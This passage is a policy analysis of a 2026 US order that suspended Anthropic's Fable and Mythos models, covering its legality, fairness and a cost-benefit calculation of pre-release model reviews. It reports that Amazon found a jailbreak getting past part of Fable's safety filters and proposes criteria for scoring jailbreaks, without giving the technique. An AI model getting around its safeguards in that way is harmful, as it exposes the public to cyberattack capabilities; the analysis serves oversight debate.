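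Officials could argue more convincingly that someone else might soon have got much further than Amazon, which got past part of the filters within two days of launch. Only those filters separate Fable from Mythos. Anthropic replies that it had set them to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak got only into that margin. Before the launch, its own staff, outside firms and government testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. That makes a quick and complete failure of the filters unlikely but still possible, since millions of users try things that testers don't.

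There was no agreed way to settle such an argument. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first and apparently on the second. The scale is sensible, and its first item is marginal risk. But Anthropic drafted it after a dispute in which the scale favours Anthropic's side, so governments should want other people to help decide how much each item counts.

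The case for including Mythos 5 in the suspension is weaker still. Anthropic had chosen a small group of users to receive this version, which had fewer safeguards. A jailbreak of Fable could at worst give the public what those users already had, so it was no reason to take Mythos away from them. Only the worry about China could justify doing that, and only for the suspect users.

The order led Anthropic to work with the government and train a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The order narrowly passes the suitability test if officials mainly wanted to force a stubborn company to fix a flaw, but it fails if the aim was to keep the abilities in Amazon's report away from attackers.

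### Would a lighter measure have been enough?

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Washington has no proportionate remedies for a flaw in a frontier model, and so resorts to emergency controls and private pressure. But officials could have improvised several lighter remedies.

Officials could have set a deadline for a repair. AISI's experts had earlier found a universal jailbreak, a much more serious kind, for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI updated its safeguards without any government order to withdraw the model. Sacks says officials asked Amodei for a repair and he refused. They could have tested that claim by sending a written demand with the evidence attached and three days to comply, and they could still have sent the export letter on the fourth day.

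However, a three-day deadline might have passed with the flaw still open, since Anthropic says the review and repair took about two weeks. In the meantime, the company could have sent many more cyber requests to an older model, as Fable already did with requests its filters blocked. Programmers would have had more harmless requests flagged by mistake during those two weeks, but people using Fable to draft a contract or analyse a survey would hardly have noticed.

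Officials could also have written a narrower order. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited covers listed countries such as China and Russia, and Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries from its models. If that block had gaps, the government could have demanded a better one instead of banning people such as a Canadian lawyer in Toronto, whose exclusion did nothing to close the gaps.

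The clearest evidence that the order was too broad is the government's second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He could have written those exemptions into the first letter. Omitting the one for Anthropic's foreign employees was a particularly bad mistake, because it barred some of the people best able to repair the model from using it.

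So the order fails the necessity test for Mythos 5 and for Anthropic's employees. It is less clear whether it fails for the public version of Fable. A pause of a few days might have been necessary if Anthropic really would not cooperate, but it is hard to see why the government needed to keep Fable off for 18 days when the company's engineers had arrived in Washington by 14 June.

### Eighteen days against the harm feared

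A defender of the order would start with what officials knew on the morning of Friday 12 June. Amazon had warned them about a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion, so it had little reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies had also called. The model behind Fable was better at hacking than any before it, and a skilled attacker who gained access might have needed only hours to do serious damage. Taking a closed model offline is easy to reverse, unlike an attack on a bank or a power grid. Both conditions for a worthwhile delay, harm that is hard to undo and a chance to learn something, seemed to hold. Even the Center for American Progress, a fierce critic of the administration, accepts that the action "may have been legitimate" in itself.

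This is a good case for a short pause, but it gets weaker with each day offline. Nobody has published an estimate of what the shutdown cost society, so suppose that Fable would have done $20 million more useful work a day than the models people used instead. Then each day offline was justified only if it cut the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by 0.2 percentage points. (The White House put the damage from NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion.) A weekend offline would have to cut the chance by 0.4 points, and an official with an alarming report and no time to check it might believe that it would. All 18 days would have to cut it by 3.6 points. By then officials had met Anthropic's engineers and could have learned that far weaker models did the same things, which should have lowered their estimate of the danger.

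Anthropic could probably afford the suspension. At the €8.3 million a day used in the earlier example, 18 days would cost a developer about €150 million. Herrera and Nolan call the controls an existential threat to the company, but Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and kept selling its other models. The controls would threaten its survival only if customers and investors expected the government to impose them again.

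Customers had only three days to start depending on Fable 5, though some did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government within two weeks. The loss to defenders is harder to measure. Judging by Project Glasswing's first month, two weeks without Mythos 5 may have delayed the discovery of several thousand serious flaws. That number overstates the harm, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and many of the flaws would have gone unrepaired for months anyway.

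Critics of the order also argue that, whatever these sums show, recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak sets a rule that would stop nearly all releases, because every frontier model has jailbreaks, as Anthropic pointed out in its statement. Such a rule would also punish behaviour that governments should want. Amazon tested a partner's product, found a weakness and reported it. If such a report can lead to a model being taken off the market by Friday night, the next company to find a flaw may keep quiet.

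IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. Some critics of the restrictions wanted more regulation in general. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the order did not improve safety, although its writer had backed every serious attempt to make AI oversight reviewable.

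On balance, the information officials had made a pause over the first weekend defensible, but not the remaining two weeks, unless they also had secret evidence much worse than Amazon's report. That evidence would most likely concern the suspected Chinese access. If that was the real reason, the government has never explained why it responded by switching off a different version of the model, which millions of ordinary people were using.

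### Did the government have the legal power?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, which takes effect immediately. The Commerce Department had sent many such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

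The letter cited two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to restrict people from every other country too.

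The most difficult legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. When a user in Brazil sends Fable a request and gets an answer, the model stays on Anthropic's computers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

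Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, since a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But ordinary software raises a similar problem. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from a finished program, and the export rules still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

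Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority was at least plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. However, he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models and not particular answers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

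The order is easiest to defend legally where it applies to people who handle the model's weights, because the weights are technology that someone could carry abroad. As Rozenshtein notes, those people are Anthropic's own staff. The government's legal argument was therefore strongest for the part of the order that most obstructed a repair and weakest for the part that affected the public.

The order also raises a free-speech problem. American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, and Bullock doubts that the order would survive a challenge on this basis. Legion makes a related claim in its lawsuit, that the models and their answers are informational materials. A limit on help with hacking is one of the easier speech restrictions to defend. The greater danger is that officials who control releases could privately demand changes to what a model tells people about politics.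 The Center for American Progress raises this possibility and points to Trump's earlier order against "woke AI". A private letter would be a convenient way to make such a demand, though there is no evidence that officials made one of Anthropic in June.

### Notice, evidence, equal treatment and appeal

A government can have the legal power to act and still use it unfairly. It owes a company at least a warning, the reasons, the same treatment as its competitors and a way to challenge the decision.

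Anthropic had very little warning. Officials had threatened it with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, but over foreign access to Mythos. It had at most a day of calls about the jailbreak before the letter came, and its sources say that officials mentioned a "national security threat" on the 1 pm call without explaining it. Real emergencies sometimes require the government to act before it explains why, but it can then give its reasons within a few days.

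By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the concern, and Harvard Law Review notes that it did not identify the military-intelligence uses it was meant to prevent. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked, among other things, which tests the department relied on, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. A company would need answers to these questions to comply or appeal.

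Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department. His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI found even the original filters extraordinarily strong, although CAISI may have formed this view after the letter went out. Publishing a dated summary of CAISI's findings would show whether it did.

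Kessler also said that no other departments had formally reviewed the order and that none had to. State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but not is-informed letters. He is probably right about the department's usual practice, but the four House members asked whether the 2018 Act requires consultation and public notice before the department treats a new technology as an emerging one.

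The government can partly justify treating Fable differently from other models. An administration official told Axios that other models did not meet the bar Mythos had set, and AISI's tests support this. A spring version of Mythos took over a simulated company network twice as often as GPT-5.5 did. Officials could therefore treat a hole in Fable's filters as more dangerous than the same hole in a weaker model's. But GPT-5.5 also had the particular abilities described in Amazon's report, and OpenAI received no letter.

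The administration's history with Anthropic makes this harder to excuse. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while the company wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to be given that label. Axios noted the oddity of one department considering Anthropic's models too dangerous for the government to use while another considered them too dangerous for foreigners. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the June order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right.

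None of this proves officials acted out of spite. Two weeks later they asked OpenAI, a company on much better terms with Trump, to limit its GPT-5.6 launch, which suggests they were worried about strong models in general. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order three days after its own. A published standard would have let outsiders judge whether the models or the companies' relationships with Trump explained the difference.

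Anthropic could get a quick reversal only by negotiating. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a challenger can mainly argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic didn't sue, perhaps because it needed the same officials' goodwill for every later model. Legion did sue, and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which was good for users but gave the court less reason to decide whether the order had been lawful, and the next company will face the same uncertainty.

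### From a voluntary programme to de facto licensing

Ten days before the letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing requirement for new models. Critics on the left and right argue that the suspension of Fable made the disclaimer meaningless. A licensing system needs a rule requiring companies to get permission and a penalty for those that don't. The executive order contains neither, but in the critics' view, the export letter imposed the penalty, and every company could infer the rule from it.

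Officials have come close to confirming this. The official who told Axios that other models did not meet the bar also said that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Companies that decline therefore risk restrictions on their models, which makes the programme only weakly voluntary.

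The terms of Fable's return support the same conclusion. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Anthropic had voluntarily done much of this for almost two years. But Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company failed to keep its commitments. This made promises that had been voluntary in May a condition of doing business in July, although no law required them and the condition applied only to Anthropic.

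The critics agree on what went wrong but disagree on how to fix it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. It worries that an administration could play favourites, for example by secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the power itself. It argues that all software has flaws that need patching, and that the government should not have a kill switch to use on an AI company each time somebody finds one. Anthropic is closer to the Center's position. It said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

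The government defends the order by saying it had no good alternative. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company, and Sacks, in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), described the order as reluctant. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The government can also point out that using an emergency power against one company does not require every company to get a licence, just as closing one restaurant after a case of food poisoning does not require every restaurant to get permission to open.

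That comparison does not settle the matter because, after Fable, OpenAI held back its next model at officials' request and waited for what Axios described as a green light. The comparison is also imperfect because a restaurant would know the hygiene code. By July, "de facto licensing" accurately described the position of the few American companies with models as strong as Mythos. It does not describe the position of smaller developers or those that publish their models' weights, whom the later framework reportedly exempts.

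Sacks had reportedly helped to stop the May draft of the order by passing on the industry's fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) replied by predicting that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach. The suspension came 17 days after they published. Trump had signed the revised order by then, but its framework was not due until August, so officials had no procedure to follow.

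### The rules that outsiders can't read

The administration finished that framework on time and kept it secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued at the start of September. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the complaint, which describes the framework as a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

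The government first responded in mid-September with 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four things: the text of the framework, the terms companies accept when they join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme.

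On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director responded on behalf of itself and three other agencies. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index the government had to supply. One entry is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claims three exemptions for it, covering classified national security information, information that another statute keeps secret, and an agency's internal deliberations and legal advice. It also says it could not separate out any part that would be safe to release.

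Some secrecy is reasonable. The NSA's benchmark questions have to stay secret, and a list of trusted partners would show hackers which companies hold an unreleased model. But seven pages are unlikely to contain a benchmark. They probably explain which models qualify, how long the review lasts and who runs it, and none of that would help an attacker.

The claim about internal deliberations looks the weakest. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that this exemption protects the discussions leading to a policy but not the final policy an agency applies, because otherwise agencies could govern by secret law. The framework was final by August, and officials briefed staff from leading AI companies on it within days. The classification claim is stronger, since courts usually defer to the government on national security and officials can share classified information with company employees who have clearance.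 Still, classifying the terms of a voluntary programme would be strange, because companies have to understand those terms to join.

The briefings also gave the largest developers an advantage that the secrecy preserves. A company that has heard the terms can submit its model early, so the review overlaps with its own preparations and adds no delay. Another company might not learn that officials consider its model state of the art until it is ready to launch, and could then lose the full 30 days, even if its model is safer.

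Foreign governments don't know what the framework requires either. Conner asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with other countries' governments. Britain's AISI examined Fable before its launch, and its tests are among the best public evidence on what frontier models can do. The public can't find out whether American companies have agreed to stop sending AISI their models. If they have, the public will know less about the next model like Fable than it did about this one.

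## A worked calculation: what each verdict has to assume

Two careful people can put the same 30-day review into the cost-benefit formula and reach opposite verdicts, because nobody knows most of the inputs well. The inputs below are illustrative round numbers, not measurements:

- Compliance costs $20 million per release.
- Delay costs society $30 million a day for 30 days.
- The review has a 5 per cent chance of causing a false block, which would cost $2 billion.
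- A catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm.
- The review has a 30 per cent chance of finding the danger and preventing that harm (d and f in the formula, multiplied together).

The cost per release is:

$20 million + (30 × $30 million) + (5% × $2 billion) = $1.02 billion

The break-even probability is:

$1.02 billion ÷ (30% × $1 trillion) = 0.34%

That is a chance of about 1 in 300 per release.

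### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Cost per release | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.02 billion | 0.34% |
| Harm of $100 billion | $1.02 billion | 3.4% |
| Harm of $10 trillion | $1.02 billion | 0.034% |
| 5% chance of prevention | $1.02 billion | 2% |
| 14-day review | $540 million | 0.18% |
| 90-day review | $2.82 billion | 0.94% |
| Review adds no delay | $120 million | 0.04% |
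| Equivalent open model after six months | $1.02 billion | 1.4% |

Delay makes up 88 per cent of the original cost, so the break-even probability depends heavily on whether the review overlaps with work the developer has to do anyway. If it overlaps completely, the probability falls to 0.04 per cent, or 1 in 2,500. The cost of each day of delay is also uncertain. In the earlier example, a two-week review cost society $30 million in total. At that daily rate, a 30-day review would break even at 0.06 per cent.

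The rows for 14 and 90 days assume that testers find as much in two weeks as in three months, which is unlikely. A 14-day review has a lower break-even probability than a 30-day one only if it has at least a 16 per cent chance of preventing the harm. Extending the review from 30 days to 90 costs another $1.8 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the extra 60 days are worth it only if they raise the chance of prevention from 30 per cent to at least 48 per cent.

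The last row assumes that the danger from the model would be spread evenly over two years if no other model had the same capabilities. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after six months, the review can prevent only the first quarter of that danger, and the chance of prevention falls from 30 per cent to 7.5 per cent. If the open model arrives after three months, the break-even probability is 2.7 per cent. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, expects this problem to grow because a capability tends to cost less to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it, which gives more people a reason to acquire it. The row leaves out repairs that defenders make during the review.

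Changing two inputs together can support almost any verdict. With $100 billion of harm and a 5 per cent chance of prevention, the review breaks even if the release has a 20 per cent chance of causing that harm, which hardly anyone would believe of a single release. With $10 trillion of harm and no added delay, the break-even chance is 0.004 per cent, about 5,000 times lower.

### What experts expect

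Several groups have asked experts to estimate the missing probability for some dangers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest study of AI and biological weapons. In that study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. At $10 million a life, a round figure close to what American agencies use, 100,000 deaths come to the $1 trillion in the calculation.

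Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model instead. It multiplies the number of people who could make a virus without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Righetti assumed that AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers plan. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own figures.

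Two surveys covered more dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, showing them each other's answers and reasons between rounds. They gave more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

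These surveys give chances per year or over several years. The last column of the table spreads the risk across ten reviewed releases a year, which is another assumption.

| Source and danger | Median or average answer | Rough risk per release |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemic in 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on a test | 0.12% |
| Righetti, epidemic started by a lone attacker, per year | 0.15% without the AI help, 1.05% with it | 0.09% |
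| Righetti's reviewers, same question | 0.1% without, 0.6% with | 0.05% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, outbreak in 2028, asked alongside the novice trial | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the results | At most 0.03% |
| Saeri and colleagues, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, over five years | 21% | At most about 0.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, death of 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid | 0.002% to 0.02% |

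The "at most" rows include harm that would happen without any new release, such as a laboratory leak or an attack with an existing weapon.

At $1 trillion of harm, all the epidemic estimates fall below the 0.34 per cent needed to justify a 30-day delay, but the first three exceed the 0.04 per cent needed to justify a review with no delay. However, $1 trillion is the least harm an epidemic of this size would do. Righetti's central figure for deaths is 2.5 million, and he values the extra risk from AI at about $100 billion a year, or $10 billion per release. A review that prevented 30 per cent of this risk would save $3 billion on average, three times its cost, while one that prevented only 5 per cent would save $500 million, about half its cost.

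Under the broader estimate from Saeri and colleagues, the delay would be justified if the harm were $1 trillion but not if it were $100 billion. Both amounts count as catastrophic by their definition.

The biological estimates support only a review that looks for biological abilities as well as cyber ones, and the current federal review reportedly centres on cyber. For cybercrime, experts in the 2026 survey forecast the losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2031 was $70 billion if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Spread over ten releases, the $24 billion difference is $2.4 billion per release. Preventing 30 per cent of that would save $720 million, which is less than the cost of a review with a delay but six times the cost of one without. This estimate of the savings is generous, because many respondents expected deception,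 such as faked voices, to drive the losses, and a hacking test would not detect that.

### How much safeguards might help

Experts think precautions could prevent much of the harm, but they were judging packages of measures, not a 30-day review. Saeri and colleagues asked them what would happen if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". With such efforts, the average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21 to 12 per cent, a reduction of 43 per cent. The researchers deliberately left the efforts undefined, so each expert may have imagined a different package.

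If all pragmatic measures together prevent 43 per cent of catastrophes, a single review that prevents 30 per cent would have to account for about 70 per cent of that effect, which seems optimistic. If the review accounted for a quarter of the effect, it would prevent about 11 per cent of catastrophes, and its break-even probability would be almost 1 per cent.

The biology study found a larger effect. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25 per cent. With safeguards, that estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, close to the original 0.3. But these safeguards included keeping frontier models' weights closed, protecting models against jailbreaks, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. A review before release could improve only the protection against jailbreaks. Closed weights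 and DNA screening would each need a separate policy, and screening would also stop attackers who never used AI.

### Why the estimates are weak

The answers vary widely. In the survey run alongside the novice trial, the middle half of the 77 respondents put the chance between 0.005 and 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly risk with AI help is 0.15 to about 13 per cent. Figures from opposite ends of these ranges could justify opposite policies.

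The forecasters' record is also mixed, with mistakes in both directions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave only a 7 to 20 per cent chance to the scores that AI models later achieved on three tests. Subject experts did better, at 21 to 44 per cent. In the novice trial, most forecasters expected too much of AI. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how quickly models would learn to answer questions and overestimated what novices could do with the answers.

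Conditional forecasts have a similar problem. Most respondents in the first biology study thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. Their forecasts implied that the yearly risk would then be about 1.5 per cent. Yet the later survey, which asked a differently composed group about a similar outbreak, still produced a median of 0.3 per cent. Either the first group had overestimated how much the test mattered, or the second had not taken o3's result into account.

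Saeri and colleagues acknowledge another possible bias. Their respondents rated only dangers in their own fields, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no reliable theory, so only judgement is left. Even a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's judgement of rare events is reliable. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better.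 A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for an entire career without anyone being able to prove it.

This is a strong objection to treating a survey's median as a measurement, especially for extinction. It is weaker for epidemics and expensive cyberattacks, which have happened before. It also doesn't favour doing nothing, since a government that allows a release without a review is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were low. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is reasonable for a long ban but less so for a review that fits into a developer's own preparations. They recommend policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, and such a review nearly qualifies, because relatively little is lost if the danger turns out to be small.

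Judging whether the true chance of harm is above or below a break-even probability takes much less precision than forecasting it, so the surveys can make some positions difficult to defend. Someone who defends a 90-day delay to prevent $1 trillion of harm has to believe the chance of that harm is at least 0.94 per cent per release, about twice the highest figure in the table. Someone who rejects even a review that adds no delay has to believe the chance is below 0.04 per cent, or that the tests are much worse than the calculation assumes. The second position is still possible, since a quarter of the forecasters in one survey put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less.

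### The assumptions behind each verdict

The critics have not published full sets of inputs, so this table uses invented figures that fit their arguments. All three rows use $1 trillion of harm.

| Verdict on the 30-day review | Chance of catastrophe per release | Chance the review prevents it | Average harm prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.1% | 30% | $300 million | $1.02 billion |
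| Too weak | 1% | 30% | $3 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Wrong target | 2% | 3% | $600 million | $1.02 billion |

The simplest reason to judge a measure **too strict** is a low estimate of the danger, but a critic can also reach this verdict by expecting high costs. Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote that "nothing about the fundamental security and safety concerns is illegitimate". He objected to delays with no clear end, and warned that restricting sales could cause a market panic that spread to energy and manufacturing companies that rely on demand from AI. If a review meant to take 30 days takes 90 and each day costs $100 million, the break-even probability is about 3 per cent. A government could answer this criticism by keeping to a deadline, without having to persuade Ball that AI is more dangerous than he thinks.

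Stratfor's and Adam Thierer's complaints would also be much harder to defend if the review added no delay and developers knew the rules.

**Too weak.** A supporter of stricter rules has to show that the next step is worth its extra cost. Showing that the review is worth its cost only justifies keeping it as it is. Suppose mandatory vetting takes 60 days, doubles the chance of a false block to 10 per cent and raises the chance of prevention to 50 per cent. Vetting then costs $1 billion more than the 30-day review and is better if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 per cent. With these inputs, the review is excessive below 0.34 per cent, inadequate above 0.5 per cent and about right in between. That middle range is much narrower than the range of experts' estimates.

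Sexton wants mandatory vetting but writes that "the goal is not to slow AI development", so he presumably assumes a delay shorter than 60 days. He also concedes that the catastrophes are still theoretical, although the abilities that could cause them already exist. His case depends on mandatory vetting being considerably more effective than voluntary review, and on an agency having enough staff to finish on time.

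**Wrong target.** People in this group may fear AI more than supporters of review do. In the table, they think a catastrophe is twice as likely, but they reject the review because they think it would hardly ever prevent one. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers safety tests before release "unlikely to be effective" because models have so many risks and uses and change so quickly. He also thinks other countries will build capable AI whatever the United States does. He would have laboratories keep detailed safety records that a government body could inspect, and would put more effort into protecting essential systems. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that countries well prepared for repeated AI accidents could overtake those that developed the technology first.

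Ball, who wants auditors to examine the whole company, partly belongs here too. However, cancelling the review would not free $1.02 billion for better defences, because most of that cost is work people couldn't do during the delay, not government spending. A government can often do both, and should choose between the review and better defences only if they need the same scarce staff or political support.

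### What the calculation leaves out

**Who bears the harm.** The formula gives a dollar of loss the same weight whoever bears it. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. A developer that gains from an early release may therefore impose a risk on people who gain nothing and never agreed to it. A review could be worth having for their sake even if its total costs slightly exceeded its total benefits, though someone would have to decide how much extra weight to give their losses.

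**Extinction.** At $10 million a life, the death of 10 per cent of humanity, about 800 million people, would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The review would then break even at a chance of about 1 in 2.4 million, so nearly any estimate of the risk would justify it. Extinction would lower the break-even chance further. The economist Charles Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1 per cent risk would justify actions that are "economically large and meaningful". Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. On such reasoning, a large enough loss can justify any policy, however little evidence there is for the danger.

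Enormous numbers can also appear on the other side. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that if only people alive today count, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because they will die anyway without the advances such AI might bring. Someone who also counts future generations would be much more cautious, and testing cannot settle that disagreement.

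**Concentration of power.** Saeri's experts gave an 18 per cent chance that AI would concentrate power catastrophically within five years, or 11 per cent with pragmatic precautions. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. A review could reduce this danger by checking what powerful companies do, or increase it by letting officials decide who gets the best models, but the formula includes neither effect.

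**Rights.** Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A cost-benefit calculation would allow officials to bar a small group from a model without evidence if everyone else gained enough. Most people would expect the group to be given reasons and a chance to appeal, regardless of the result.

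The calculation covers one release, but a rule can last for decades. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent per release for two years. With ten releases a year, the original 30-day review produces a net benefit of $9.6 billion over that time. If defences then improve and the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but nobody repeals the rule, it produces a net loss of $7.2 billion a year, which wipes out the earlier benefit in 16 months. An expiry date would make officials repeat the calculation with new evidence before that happened.
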